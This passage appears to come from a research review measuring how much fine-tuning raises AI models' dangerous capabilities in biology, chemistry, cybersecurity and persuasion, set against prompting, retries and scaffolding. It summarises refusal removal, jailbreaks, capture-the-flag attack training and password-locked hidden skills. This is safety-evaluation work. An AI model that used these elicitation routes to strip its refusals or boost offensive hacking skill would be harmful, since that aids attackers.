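Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's mistakes had little to do with cybersecurity. It misjudged time limits, wasted time on slow commands, called tools incorrectly and abandoned promising approaches too early. On the ranges, it underused hints. They were not surprised that training on 264 more challenges changed little, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent skills.

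The explanation fits the failures OpenAI's researchers saw, but they did not test it by fixing the general problems and checking whether scores rose. It also suggests that scaffolding may be able to help more than their experiments showed. Software that tracks the time left, cuts off slow commands or keeps a list of unexplored approaches could correct some of these mistakes without any training. The scaffold they tried, which picked the best of several next actions, does not directly address any of these mistakes. They acknowledge that earlier researchers improved performance with scaffolds that store progress and divide work among several copies of a model.

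The small fine-tuning gain in cybersecurity does not mean that prompting and tools had already brought out everything gpt-oss could do, because both methods may have fallen short. The result also depends on the model. One with less agent training might gain more from the same challenges. For a newer model that rarely makes these mistakes, security knowledge might instead limit performance, and such challenges can teach that knowledge.

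### Which way the limits push

Some weaknesses of the study make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it could become. The training sets were small and uneven; for example, they covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not restore the filtered biology documents. Outside reviewers urged OpenAI to use the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI declined because it had tried such methods on some evaluations and expected little further gain from using them on the rest.

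The study also measured only what a strong team could do with mid-2025 methods, and attackers can apply later methods to the published weights.

The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune these models, and most of them had no browser. Jailbreaks and repeated sampling were used to get past refusals, but these give much less help than gpt-oss received. Their scores below therefore understate what an attacker could already do with the other models.

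| Model | Tacit knowledge | Free response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, fully trained, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

Without any special training, two of the three rivals beat the fully trained gpt-oss on free response, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on tacit knowledge. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss led the best rival by 7 points, and even the original version led by almost 5. Both leads are statistically significant. This test also relied most on unpublished, hands-on knowledge, so the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is weakest there.

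SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the adversarially trained versions did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The DeepSeek comparison is uncertain because the researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a substitute for DeepSeek with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated the trained gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

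### How the result entered the release decision

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had to decide whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to that level, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

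For the first question, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below High. If a heavily trained gpt-oss still scored lower than o3, it was probably below High too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The margin for error in biology was also small, because OpenAI had begun treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High that July.

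The answer to the second question depended partly on timing, since gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance a few weeks earlier. OpenAI began by comparing it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI concluded, partly from their scores, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much better than the last open release, a series of small improvements could take open models past a dangerous level without any single release appearing to be the cause. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

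OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. The first version of the paper described the results as one factor in that decision, along with threat models and available safeguards. In the version for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Wallace and colleagues wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

Task-specific training probably did not change the decision, since it raised scores only slightly and took none past an expert level. But OpenAI could not have known that beforehand. Anyone can train the model's weights, so a low score from a helpful-only version would not have shown whether a well-funded attacker could do much better. After the study, OpenAI could answer that question for the methods it had tried.

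### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The question has become more pressing as open models have improved. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but reports that open models remain far behind on safety. Weak safeguards make removing a model's refusals easier or unnecessary, but they are little evidence of how much further an attacker could raise its skill by training it.

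It is unverified whether Amazon did worst-case fine-tuning on Ergo, Mistral on Large 4, or Moonshot and DeepSeek on their recent models. The gpt-oss results can't substitute for such tests because they come from one model, which had already received extensive agent training and still failed at basic parts of an agent's work. A comparable test of a newer model would be most useful if its developer published separate scores for refusal removal, tools and task-specific training, and gave rival models the same treatment.

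## Training against scaffolding in agent and cybersecurity tasks

Security training barely changed gpt-oss's scores, but this result comes from one model with simple scaffolds. Scaffolding does more in tasks that take many steps than in tasks with a single answer, because it also determines how many steps the model can take and how much of its earlier work it can still see. Yet most studies of such tasks compare the trained model with an untrained one that lacks the best available scaffolding.

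### OpenAI's training and METR's additions

In March 2024, METR measured how much agents built on GPT-4 improved after pretraining. It used 195 tasks, including programming exercises, server repairs, web research and estimation puzzles. With only pretraining, the model succeeded on 5 per cent of them in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 succeeded on 30 per cent in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold in stages and reached 38 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals for the last two figures are about 6 points either side, and the 8-point rise between them was not statistically significant.

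The jump from 5 to 30 per cent starts from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it is not a fine-tuning gain as defined earlier. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and acknowledges that more work would probably have narrowed the gap. The result mainly shows why evaluators should not treat a raw pretrained model's score as the limit of its capability.

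The smaller step combines several changes. METR adopted OpenAI's chat format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model picked one. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The model doing the task kept its original weights, as it did when a scorer was used in the persuasion experiments, so this is scaffolding with a trained part. METR did not fine-tune the acting model on good demonstrations, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered only supervised training. The 8 points are therefore weak evidence of how much task-specific fine-tuning would have added.

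Few of the tasks were hazardous. Two came from a hacking course and carried 2 per cent of the weight, while question answering and reasoning carried about 60 per cent. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 more on everyday tasks than on dangerous ones, so its dangerous skills may have had more room to improve. But METR had picked tasks that its agents could sometimes solve, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. METR tentatively concluded that a model with competent agent training is hard to improve dramatically.

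### Training on capture-the-flag challenges

Academic researchers have since trained open models on capture-the-flag challenges, where finding the hidden string clearly shows that an attempt succeeded. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 9,464 simulated attempts written by a stronger open model, DeepSeek-V3. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same team, repeated this with only 486 attempts, all real and successful.

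Both papers tested the models in the same scaffold on three benchmarks excluded from the training data: InterCode-CTF (high school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The table converts the published percentages into the number of challenges solved, with one attempt at each.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | Total (of 323) |
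|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 (22.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B, CTF-Dojo training | 76 | 20 | 7 | 103 (31.9%) |
| Qwen3-32B, Cyber-Zero training | 75 | 26 | 7 | 108 (33.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, no added training | 75 | 12 | 11 | 98 (30.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no added training | 78 | 32 | 10 | 120 (37.2%) |

Training added 10 to 11 percentage points overall, which is too large a gain to be due to chance with 323 challenges. The gain on Cybench was only five challenges and could be due to chance.

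The untrained Qwen3 had no worked examples, and nobody tuned the scaffold for it. The strongest untrained baseline in *Cyber-Zero* was repeated sampling. Zhuo and colleagues allowed two smaller Qwen3 models up to five attempts per challenge, and the trained versions solved more than the untrained ones at every number of attempts. On NYU CTF Bench, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7 per cent of challenges with one attempt, while the untrained one solved 3.0 per cent with two. But the researchers wrote their training examples in the format that the scaffold requires, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that scaffold.

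The same training can look much more powerful when a model starts from a low score. *Cyber-Zero* includes two other 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, one of which had already been trained narrowly on software engineering. Cybersecurity training raised that model's score from 12.7 to 26.3 per cent and the other's from 23.2 to 27.9 per cent, so the gains were 13.6 and 4.6 points even though the final scores were close. A smaller software-engineering model scored zero on all three benchmarks before training, and the researchers found from reading its attempts that it was failing to follow basic instructions.

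The CTF-Dojo model got most of the Cyber-Zero gain from about a twentieth of the examples, which might suggest that training brought out a skill the model already had. Other results suggest that training taught something new. Password-locked models often recovered most of a hidden skill after a handful of demonstrations, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model's score kept rising almost steadily up to 486 examples. Training on 100 examples did not improve the 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 20.1 per cent before and 19.8 per cent after. However, smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps, so these results don't show how much of the skill was new.

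Both trained models outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which had supplied much of their training material. This is less surprising because the researchers kept only successful attempts, often produced with hints, so Qwen3 was imitating DeepSeek-V3's successes rather than its typical performance. An evaluator with no stronger model to copy could in principle train a model on its own successful attempts.

### Training or retrying on a fixed budget

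Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried roughly that in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They asked what an attacker could gain from eight hours on one H100 chip, costing under $36, without help from a stronger model. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 36 InterCode-CTF challenges and used another 54 for development. For self-training, they fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at the development challenges.

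They compared this with methods that left the weights alone. The model could retry, take more steps per attempt, revise its prompt after each failure, or redesign the scaffold before the test began. The paper's counts of failed challenges allow a rough comparison:

| Method | Attempts per challenge | Average unsolved (of 36) | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original scaffold | 1 | 16.2 | 55% |
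| Self-training | 1 | 16.8 | 53% |
| Redesigned scaffold | 1 | 13.2 | 63% |
| Plain retries | 10 | 7.0 | 81% |
| Retries with revised prompts | 10 | 6.7 | 81% |

Self-training brought no improvement in these counts. According to the paper's text, however, the self-trained model consistently outperformed the original. The counts and the text may be based on different sets of runs. Another estimate in the same paper puts the untrained model at 15.1 unsolved challenges instead of 16.2, so a difference of one challenge is well within the noise. Whichever version is right, self-training had a small effect compared with retrying. Similarly, in the chemistry experiments, Llama gained almost nothing from training on its own answers.

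Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt revision poses the highest risk of the methods they tried. But after ten attempts its lead over plain retries was only about 0.3 of a challenge, so most of the benefit came from having ten attempts. The improvement of more than 40 per cent given in the abstract is relative to a starting success rate of 58 per cent, so it amounts to at least 23 percentage points. The attacker gets this improvement without any training.

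The eight-hour budget put self-training at a disadvantage. Collecting attempts, training and testing used 7.1 hours, which left room for at most three attempts per challenge, whereas the untrained model could make 33. But an attacker only has to train the model once to use it on any number of targets, while retries take the same number of hours again for each new target. With thousands of targets instead of 36, training would take far fewer hours per target.

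Retries also work only on targets that tolerate repeated failure, and Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the risk to those targets separately. When the attacker gets only one attempt, they must improve the agent beforehand, by training it or redesigning the scaffold. Here the agent solved an average of three more challenges with the redesigned scaffold than with the original.

A better scaffold helped because some failures didn't come from gaps in security knowledge. In a typical run, the model failed about three of the 16 unsolved challenges because the scaffold couldn't parse its replies, nearly four because the conversation exceeded its input limit, and one because it kept repeating the same command. The redesigned scaffold eliminated the unreadable replies.

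### Gains on the home test and elsewhere

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results on small models. In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on automatically generated exercises in finding text hidden on a Unix computer. They tested two trained versions, one of which had first been trained briefly by imitation to learn the required format.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Held-out exercises from the same generator (225 trials) | InterCode-CTF (of 100) |
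|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.6% | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 32 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 43.6% | 23 |

The version that improved most on the researchers' own exercises did not improve at all on the outside benchmark. The exercises used hiding techniques absent from training, so they were a proper test by the usual standard. An evaluator who relied on them alone would have reported a gain of 32 points. The 9-point gain on InterCode-CTF is small enough to be chance, and Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once. They did not give the untrained model extra attempts or a better scaffold.

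*Cyber-Zero* shows how much that might have mattered. An untrained Qwen3-8B there solved 38 of 91 InterCode-CTF challenges. Even if the nine challenges that Zhuo and colleagues left out are counted as failures, that is 38 out of 100, better than either trained version in *unix-ctf*. *Cyber-Zero* allowed 40 steps per attempt instead of 20 and repaired some broken challenges, among other differences. Together, these differences raised the score more than the reinforcement learning did.

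Small specialist models also remain far behind the best general ones. *CT0* (2026) describes a model with about 4 billion parameters that, with one attempt at each of 171 Cybench subtasks, solved 21.1 per cent after specialisation, up from 7.6 per cent for its base model. The strongest baseline for judging risk, however, is a frontier model that the user has not trained further on security. The best models now solve more than 80 per cent of whole Cybench challenges when they get three attempts with hundreds of steps in each. *CT0* switched to subtasks with a tight budget partly because whole challenges no longer separate the leading models.

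### How far the untrained baseline can move

Every gain described so far depends on how well the researchers supported the untrained model. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves that support without changing the model's weights. After each failed attempt, the model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites parts of its own scaffold before trying again. On NYU CTF Bench, the open model Kimi-K2.5 solved 30.4 per cent of challenges in one attempt and 39.6 per cent within 16 attempts without revising its scaffold. When it revised its scaffold, it solved 54.7 per cent within 16 attempts.

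The pattern held for all four models tested. Across capture-the-flag challenges, simulated break-ins and known software flaws, self-revision scored an average of 13.6 percentage points higher than 16 plain attempts and used 17.5 per cent fewer tokens. Plain retries helped very little after the fourth attempt, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken that plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

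On NYU CTF Bench alone, self-revision added between 8.9 and 15.2 points, while Cyber-Zero training added 8.8 points to Qwen3-32B. A study with a fixed scaffold can therefore leave out an improvement as large as the one it attributes to fine-tuning. These results don't show that scaffolding beats training, because the models and the number of attempts differ. Fan and colleagues did not test a trained model, which might gain just as much from revising its scaffold. Their method needs repeated attempts at the same target and a clear signal of success, and some real attacks offer neither.

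Scaffold choice can matter even when the model doesn't adapt the scaffold to each target. On assistant tasks, Starace found a gap of 14 to 28 points between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences for GPT-5.5 in the same study were only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found the opposite. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made scaffolds with a separate planning step more useful than usual.

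METR reached a more reassuring result in February 2026. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measured time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did so with GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

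A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain this, since raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. The commercial tools may have done worse because their makers designed them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to answer. METR also thinks better prompts in its versions of the tools could have helped moderately. It did not test the variant of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained specifically for Codex.

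These findings are compatible. METR compared one competent scaffold with another, and had already picked a suitable one for each model. In its 2024 study, two popular public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same version of GPT-4. So a bad scaffold can lower scores a lot, while switching between good general-purpose scaffolds may raise them very little. Adapting the scaffold to each target, as in *CyberEvolver*, takes more attempts and seems to raise scores more. A study of fine-tuning should let the model that hasn't been fine-tuned use an adapted scaffold whenever a real attacker could.

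### Models already trained as agents

Fine-tuning will probably add less to newer models. Wallace and colleagues thought security training added little to gpt-oss because OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent skills, which make up much of what hacking exercises teach. Zhuo and colleagues noticed that their trained models had become better at coping with noisy output and avoiding dead ends. The explanation also fits the large share of basic handling errors that Wei and colleagues counted in an older model.

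Some evidence conflicts with this. Cyber-Zero training raised the scores of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters by 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points, so the gains did not shrink as the models became more capable. Agent training also doesn't always transfer to other tasks, as the results for the software-engineering models showed. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that security training still improved three newer Qwen models, by an average of 23.76 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of flaws in real software, and 10.49 per cent on capture-the-flag challenges. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points.

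Gains from training could also shrink at the frontier because, as in chemistry, there is no better model for the strongest one to imitate. A small gain would then be a poor guide to what an attacker with better training data could achieve.

A developer could separate these explanations by saving copies of one frontier model at several points in its agent training. It would remove refusals from every copy, give each the same security training, and measure the gain over that copy's best scaffold. If general agent training replaces security training, later copies should gain less. If the gain stays level, the model probably lacks security knowledge that agent training doesn't supply.

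The tests would have to be hard enough for 2026 models, since the best of them can gain at most 20 points on Cybench's whole challenges. Simulated networks with credit for each completed stage would leave more room for improvement and avoid the uninformative scores of zero seen on OpenAI's cyber ranges. At least one test should come from a different source than the training exercises, because of what happened in *unix-ctf*. Several training runs would show how much of the gain was luck. It would also help to sort the remaining failures into security mistakes and general ones.

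None of the fine-tuning studies here ran this experiment on a 2026 frontier model. External evaluators could run the last part if they had permission to fine-tune, but only the developer has the earlier copies.

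## How large and how consistent the gains are

Published gains from fine-tuning range from slightly below zero to about 40 percentage points. The largest are in models whose makers had first hidden or removed a skill. Among unaltered models, one of the largest is the 26 points that METR (2024) measured between raw GPT-4 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions rather than to do a specific task.

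The table lists the main comparisons. Both sides of each comparison start from the same model, so the last column covers the four other conditions of a fair comparison: no refusals on either side ("refusals"), equal tools and computing budget ("tools"), test questions kept out of training ("held-out test"), and serious work on the untrained version ("effort"). The column lists a condition only if the published account clearly shows that the researchers met it. The sign ≈ marks a rough 95 per cent range calculated from published figures.

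| Domain | Study and model | Training | Strongest untrained baseline | Gain | Uncertainty | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Kaunismaa and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Imitating Claude's answers | 20 worked examples | +21 points of gap recovered | ≈ 13 to 29 | Refusals, tools, held-out test |
| Biology | Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Mostly reinforcement learning | Refusals removed, browsing | +0.3 to +4.6 points on four tests | 1 or 2 points could be chance | Refusals, tools, held-out test |
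| Biology | Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best of six tampering attacks, including fine-tuning | Best of five prompt attacks | −4 points | At most 16 training steps | Tools, held-out test, effort |
| Cybersecurity | Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Reinforcement learning | 12 attempts with a terminal | Slight rise | Within the original model's interval | Refusals, tools, held-out test |
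| Cybersecurity | Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Imitating DeepSeek-V3's attempts | One attempt, same scaffold | +10 and +11 points | ≈ 5 to 18 for the larger | Tools, held-out test |
| Cybersecurity | Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitating its own successes | One attempt (ten attempts did far better) | −2 points | Within the noise | Tools, held-out test, effort |
| Cybersecurity | Bradway and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning, with or without imitation first | One attempt, same scaffold | 0 and +9 points on an outside test | One training run each | Tools, held-out test |
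| Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues, two Llama 3.1 models | Imitating persuasive conversations | Same eight prompts | +0.26 points of attitude change | ≈ −0.2 to +0.7 | Tools, held-out test |
| Persuasion | Dalmiere and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Imitating persuasive arguments | None (the baseline had other fine-tuning) | +0.30 standard deviations | 835 participants | None clearly |
| Everyday agent tasks | METR, GPT-4 | OpenAI's general training | Raw model with a worked example | +26 points | ≈ 20 to 32 | Tools, held-out test |
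| Hidden skills | *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 7B models | Imitating good demonstrations | Locked model, plain prompt | Nearly the whole gap on three of four tasks | Three random seeds | Tools, held-out test |
| Hidden skills | Taylor and colleagues, "Oak" (70B) | Imitating one demonstration per task | Best prompt | +27 points | Inflated, because the test scores decided which version to keep | Tools |
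| Removed knowledge | Che and colleagues, Llama-3-8B after unlearning | Best of six tampering attacks | Best of five prompt attacks | +7 to +40 points | One base model | Tools, held-out test, effort |

No row meets all four conditions. The chemistry range is especially rough because it assumes the main result has the same standard error as a similar run in the same paper.

### Why an average would mislead

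The gains are in different units. The 21 points in chemistry are a percentage of the gap between two particular models, the 11 points for Qwen3-32B are a percentage of challenges solved, and the 0.26 points in persuasion are a shift on an opinion scale. Changing the grader can also change a gain greatly. When Kaunismaa and colleagues graded by counting keywords, fine-tuning recovered 61.5 per cent of the gap and the best few-shot prompt recovered 21.1 per cent, which would make the chemistry gain 40 points instead of 21. The table omits the security results from Li and colleagues because their unit is unclear.

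Converting everything to the compute-equivalent gain would seem to solve this. The conversion needs a curve showing how scores rise with training compute, and the persuasion study has one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much compute were 1.59 points more persuasive on average. A gain of g points is therefore worth multiplying the compute by

10^(g / 1.59)

By this formula, imitation training had the same effect as using about 1.5 times the compute. The scorer that picked the most persuasive of several replies was equivalent to about 29 times the compute with the Llama models, and the best prompt to about 28 times. But the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 2.13 points, so the scorer's figure could be anywhere from 12 to nearly 150 times. The researchers found no reliable slope among models that had received their developers' own later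 training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so the conversion does not work for these models, which matter most.

METR made a cruder comparison, between the gain from training and the gain from a newer generation of model. OpenAI's training added 26 points, about as much as METR's best agent gained by moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. However, METR had tuned its agents mainly for GPT-4, so it may have overestimated the difference between the generations and made the training gain look small by comparison.

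Even if all the results were in the same unit, their average would mostly reflect which experiments people had happened to run. The people who built the locked and unlearned models decided how much capability there was to recover, and several rows share a base model or a research team.

### Refusals

Much of the variation in headline figures comes from refusals. For example, most of the rise in gpt-oss's free-response biology score came from removing them.

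Refusals explain much less of the variation in the table. Training added 21 points in chemistry even though the baseline's refusals had already been removed, and it added almost nothing on the cybersecurity tasks, which gpt-oss never refused. Refusals could still affect the persuasion result from Dalmiere and colleagues, because their starting model sometimes refused.

### Earlier training on similar tasks

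Wallace and colleagues suggest that a model gains less from training on skills it has already practised. The largest and smallest gains in the table fit this suggestion. Raw GPT-4 gained 26 points, and gpt-oss gained almost nothing in cybersecurity.

The rows in between fit the pattern less well. Cyber-Zero training helped larger Qwen3 models about as much as smaller ones, but this is only weak evidence against it, since the models may have had much the same earlier training. The unaltered Llama-3-8B-Instruct is harder to explain, because it is far weaker than gpt-oss and still gained nothing from training over the best prompt, though that training was very short.

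Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that as models improve, simple scaffolding such as basic tools and prompts adds less, but elaborate scaffolding with many steps and tools can add more. If they are right, studies that give strong models only basic scaffolding will increasingly understate what those models can do without fine-tuning. They support their argument with examples, such as AI systems that found previously unknown software flaws, but they did not run a controlled comparison.

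### A stronger model as teacher

Two rows show a clear gain on an outside test for an unaltered model that could already follow instructions: Llama in chemistry and Qwen3-32B in cybersecurity. Both learned from a stronger model. Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder gained little or nothing from training on their own answers.

In their chemistry study, Kaunismaa and colleagues also varied the teacher while keeping the student, Llama, the same. The trained Llama improved with each newer Anthropic or OpenAI model they used as the teacher.

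A better teacher is not always enough, though. Imitating a precursor of o3 did not help gpt-oss with cyberattacks, and imitating conversations mostly generated by GPT-4o barely changed how persuasive the Llama models were. For models with hidden skills, even a much weaker teacher can help. In a check on the password-locked models, training on a weak model's answers slightly raised scores on two of four tasks, although the locked models were already imitating that weak model.

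### Resemblance between training and test

In chemistry, training material helped more the closer it was to the test. Material about chemical weapons closed 50.9 per cent of the gap, even though the researchers had filtered out the agents in the test. Material about harmless organic synthesis, with the same teacher, closed 33.7 per cent. The difference of about 17 percentage points is roughly half of what Llama gained when its teacher changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus.

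When a test resembles the training data, a gain can also look more general than it is. The Qwen3-8B model, for example, improved only on exercises like those in its training. Resemblance does not guarantee a gain, either. Training gpt-oss to find planted mistakes in laboratory procedures barely raised its scores on the two troubleshooting tests.

### Effort on the untrained version

The chemistry gain would have been 39 points instead of 21 if the researchers had compared the trained model only with a plain prompt. In cybersecurity, the choice of baseline can matter more than the training. The model Wei and colleagues tested gained far more from retries than from self-training, and Qwen3-8B gained more from a more generous setup than from reinforcement learning.

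Token budgets have a similar effect outside safety testing. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

However, fine-tuning does not always add much, even when the baseline has only simple scaffolding. OpenAI used simple scaffolds for gpt-oss and still found that security training had almost no effect.

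These five explanations are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Qwen3-32B had a stronger teacher, training examples in the right format and a baseline that nobody had tuned, and any of these could explain why it gained more than gpt-oss. Thirteen rows are far too few to separate their effects statistically. The best evidence comes from studies that changed one thing and held the rest fixed. These support teacher quality and the resemblance between training and test as explanations in chemistry, and the effort put into the baseline in cybersecurity. Earlier agent training plausibly has an effect too, but none of the studies in the table isolated it.

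### Biases in both directions

Most of the clear gains on unaltered models come from papers that introduce a training method or an attack, whose authors had a reason to want it to work. The weakest results come from papers with other purposes. OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, Wei and colleagues were comparing ways to spend a fixed budget, and Hackenburg and colleagues were studying persuasion in general. This pattern is consistent with publication bias, but the studies also differ in models, teachers and tests. There are too few studies to estimate how many disappointing results went unpublished.

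The same bias probably affects prompting and scaffolding. Fan and colleagues, for example, reported large gains from a scaffold they were introducing. Unpublished failures could therefore inflate the reported gains from either these methods or fine-tuning. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, but the purpose is to share knowledge inside the institute, so this does not correct the public record.

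Other biases make fine-tuning look weaker than it could be. Public training sets are small. OpenAI's had 264 security challenges, and Wei and colleagues trained on 33 successful attempts. Computing budgets are small too. Kaunismaa and colleagues compressed Llama to 4 bits per weight and trained only an adapter. Training the whole model might have given a larger gain, though nobody has checked. Outside researchers can rarely train the strongest models. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and Hackenburg and colleagues left closed models out of their imitation training for a similar reason.

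Some attackers may also have restricted resources that no public study can use, such as classified data or a private list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues call the improvement from combining a model with such resources "asset gain". They concede that its size is very hard to estimate, and it applies only to the few organisations that hold these resources.

The two sets of biases do not simply cancel out. A weak baseline inflates the gain measured in the experiment itself. A small training set can leave that measurement correct but make it a poor forecast of what a well-equipped attacker would achieve. So the chemistry gain might shrink if Llama had a search tool, yet still be smaller than the gain an attacker with a better teacher would get.

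### What broader reviews add

Reviews of elicitation report large gains but do not separate out how much comes from fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the enhancements they surveyed typically improved performance on relevant benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Their categories were tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among answers, and better data. Fine-tuning has no category of its own but is part of some of these, for instance when it teaches a model to use a tool. Davidson and colleagues also estimated that each enhancement had a one-time cost of less than 10 per cent of the original training cost, and often less than 0.1 per cent, so cost alone would not stop many attackers.

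AISI gives a similar range of 5 to 20 times in its 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments. All the techniques it lists there leave the weights unchanged. It describes current methods as "often inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks", which agrees with the spread in the table.

Goemans and colleagues group fine-tuning for a narrow purpose with scaffolds and tools under "systems gain". They cite a result from Davidson and colleagues in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would. That result shows how large the gain can be in one favourable case, but it is little evidence of the usual gain over a well-supported baseline. Goemans and colleagues call for better measurements of such gains and suggest that developers ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute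 ceiling. Developers could meet both needs by reporting separate scores with and without fine-tuning, under the same limits on resources and time.

### The range in each domain

In biology, the gpt-oss results support a gain of about 0 to 5 percentage points over a refusal-free model with browsing. The upper figure rises to 9 points if all the improvement from browsing is attributed to training. The small negative result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct does little to change this estimate, because the training was so short.

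In the one usable comparison for chemistry, fine-tuning recovered about 21 points more of the gap than prompting did. The gain would probably have been larger with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, but its size is unknown because the researchers did not test a few-shot prompt built from that model's answers.

In cybersecurity, gains on outside benchmarks range from about zero to 11 points with a fixed scaffold. The specialised *CT0* model improved by 13.5 points on the subtasks of Cybench challenges, from a very low starting score. No comparison shows how much of these gains would remain if the model without fine-tuning were given many attempts and a scaffold adapted to each target.

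The larger persuasion study is consistent with a gain from imitation training of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 points of attitude change. Dalmiere and colleagues' result suggests a larger effect, but their study has no untrained baseline.

The next table sorts the evidence for unaltered models by type of training. A dash means that none of the studies discussed here made a usable comparison.

| Domain | Imitating a stronger model | Reinforcement learning | Imitating its own answers |
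|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +21 points of gap recovered | – | Little or no gain |
| Biology | – | +0.3 to +4.6 points | – |
| Cybersecurity | +10 and +11 points (Qwen3-32B), no gain (gpt-oss) | Slight rise (gpt-oss), 0 and +9 points (Qwen3-8B) | −2 points |
| Persuasion | +0.26 points of attitude change | – | – |
| AI research | – | – | – |

Rows for nuclear and radiological knowledge, deception and unconstrained autonomy would also contain only dashes. None of the results in the filled cells comes from a 2026 frontier model, and none includes a baseline with both its refusals removed and a scaffold adapted to the task.

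## What outside evaluators have been able to test

Before a frontier model's release, only its developer and the evaluators the developer gives access to can measure how much fine-tuning adds. Developers have occasionally reported fine-tuning their own models for specific tasks. None of the system cards, safety frameworks and reviews discussed below describes an external evaluator fine-tuning an unreleased model.

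### OpenAI's commitment, before and after 2025

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI committed to testing both base models with tailored prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. It said it would repeat these tests before, during and after training.

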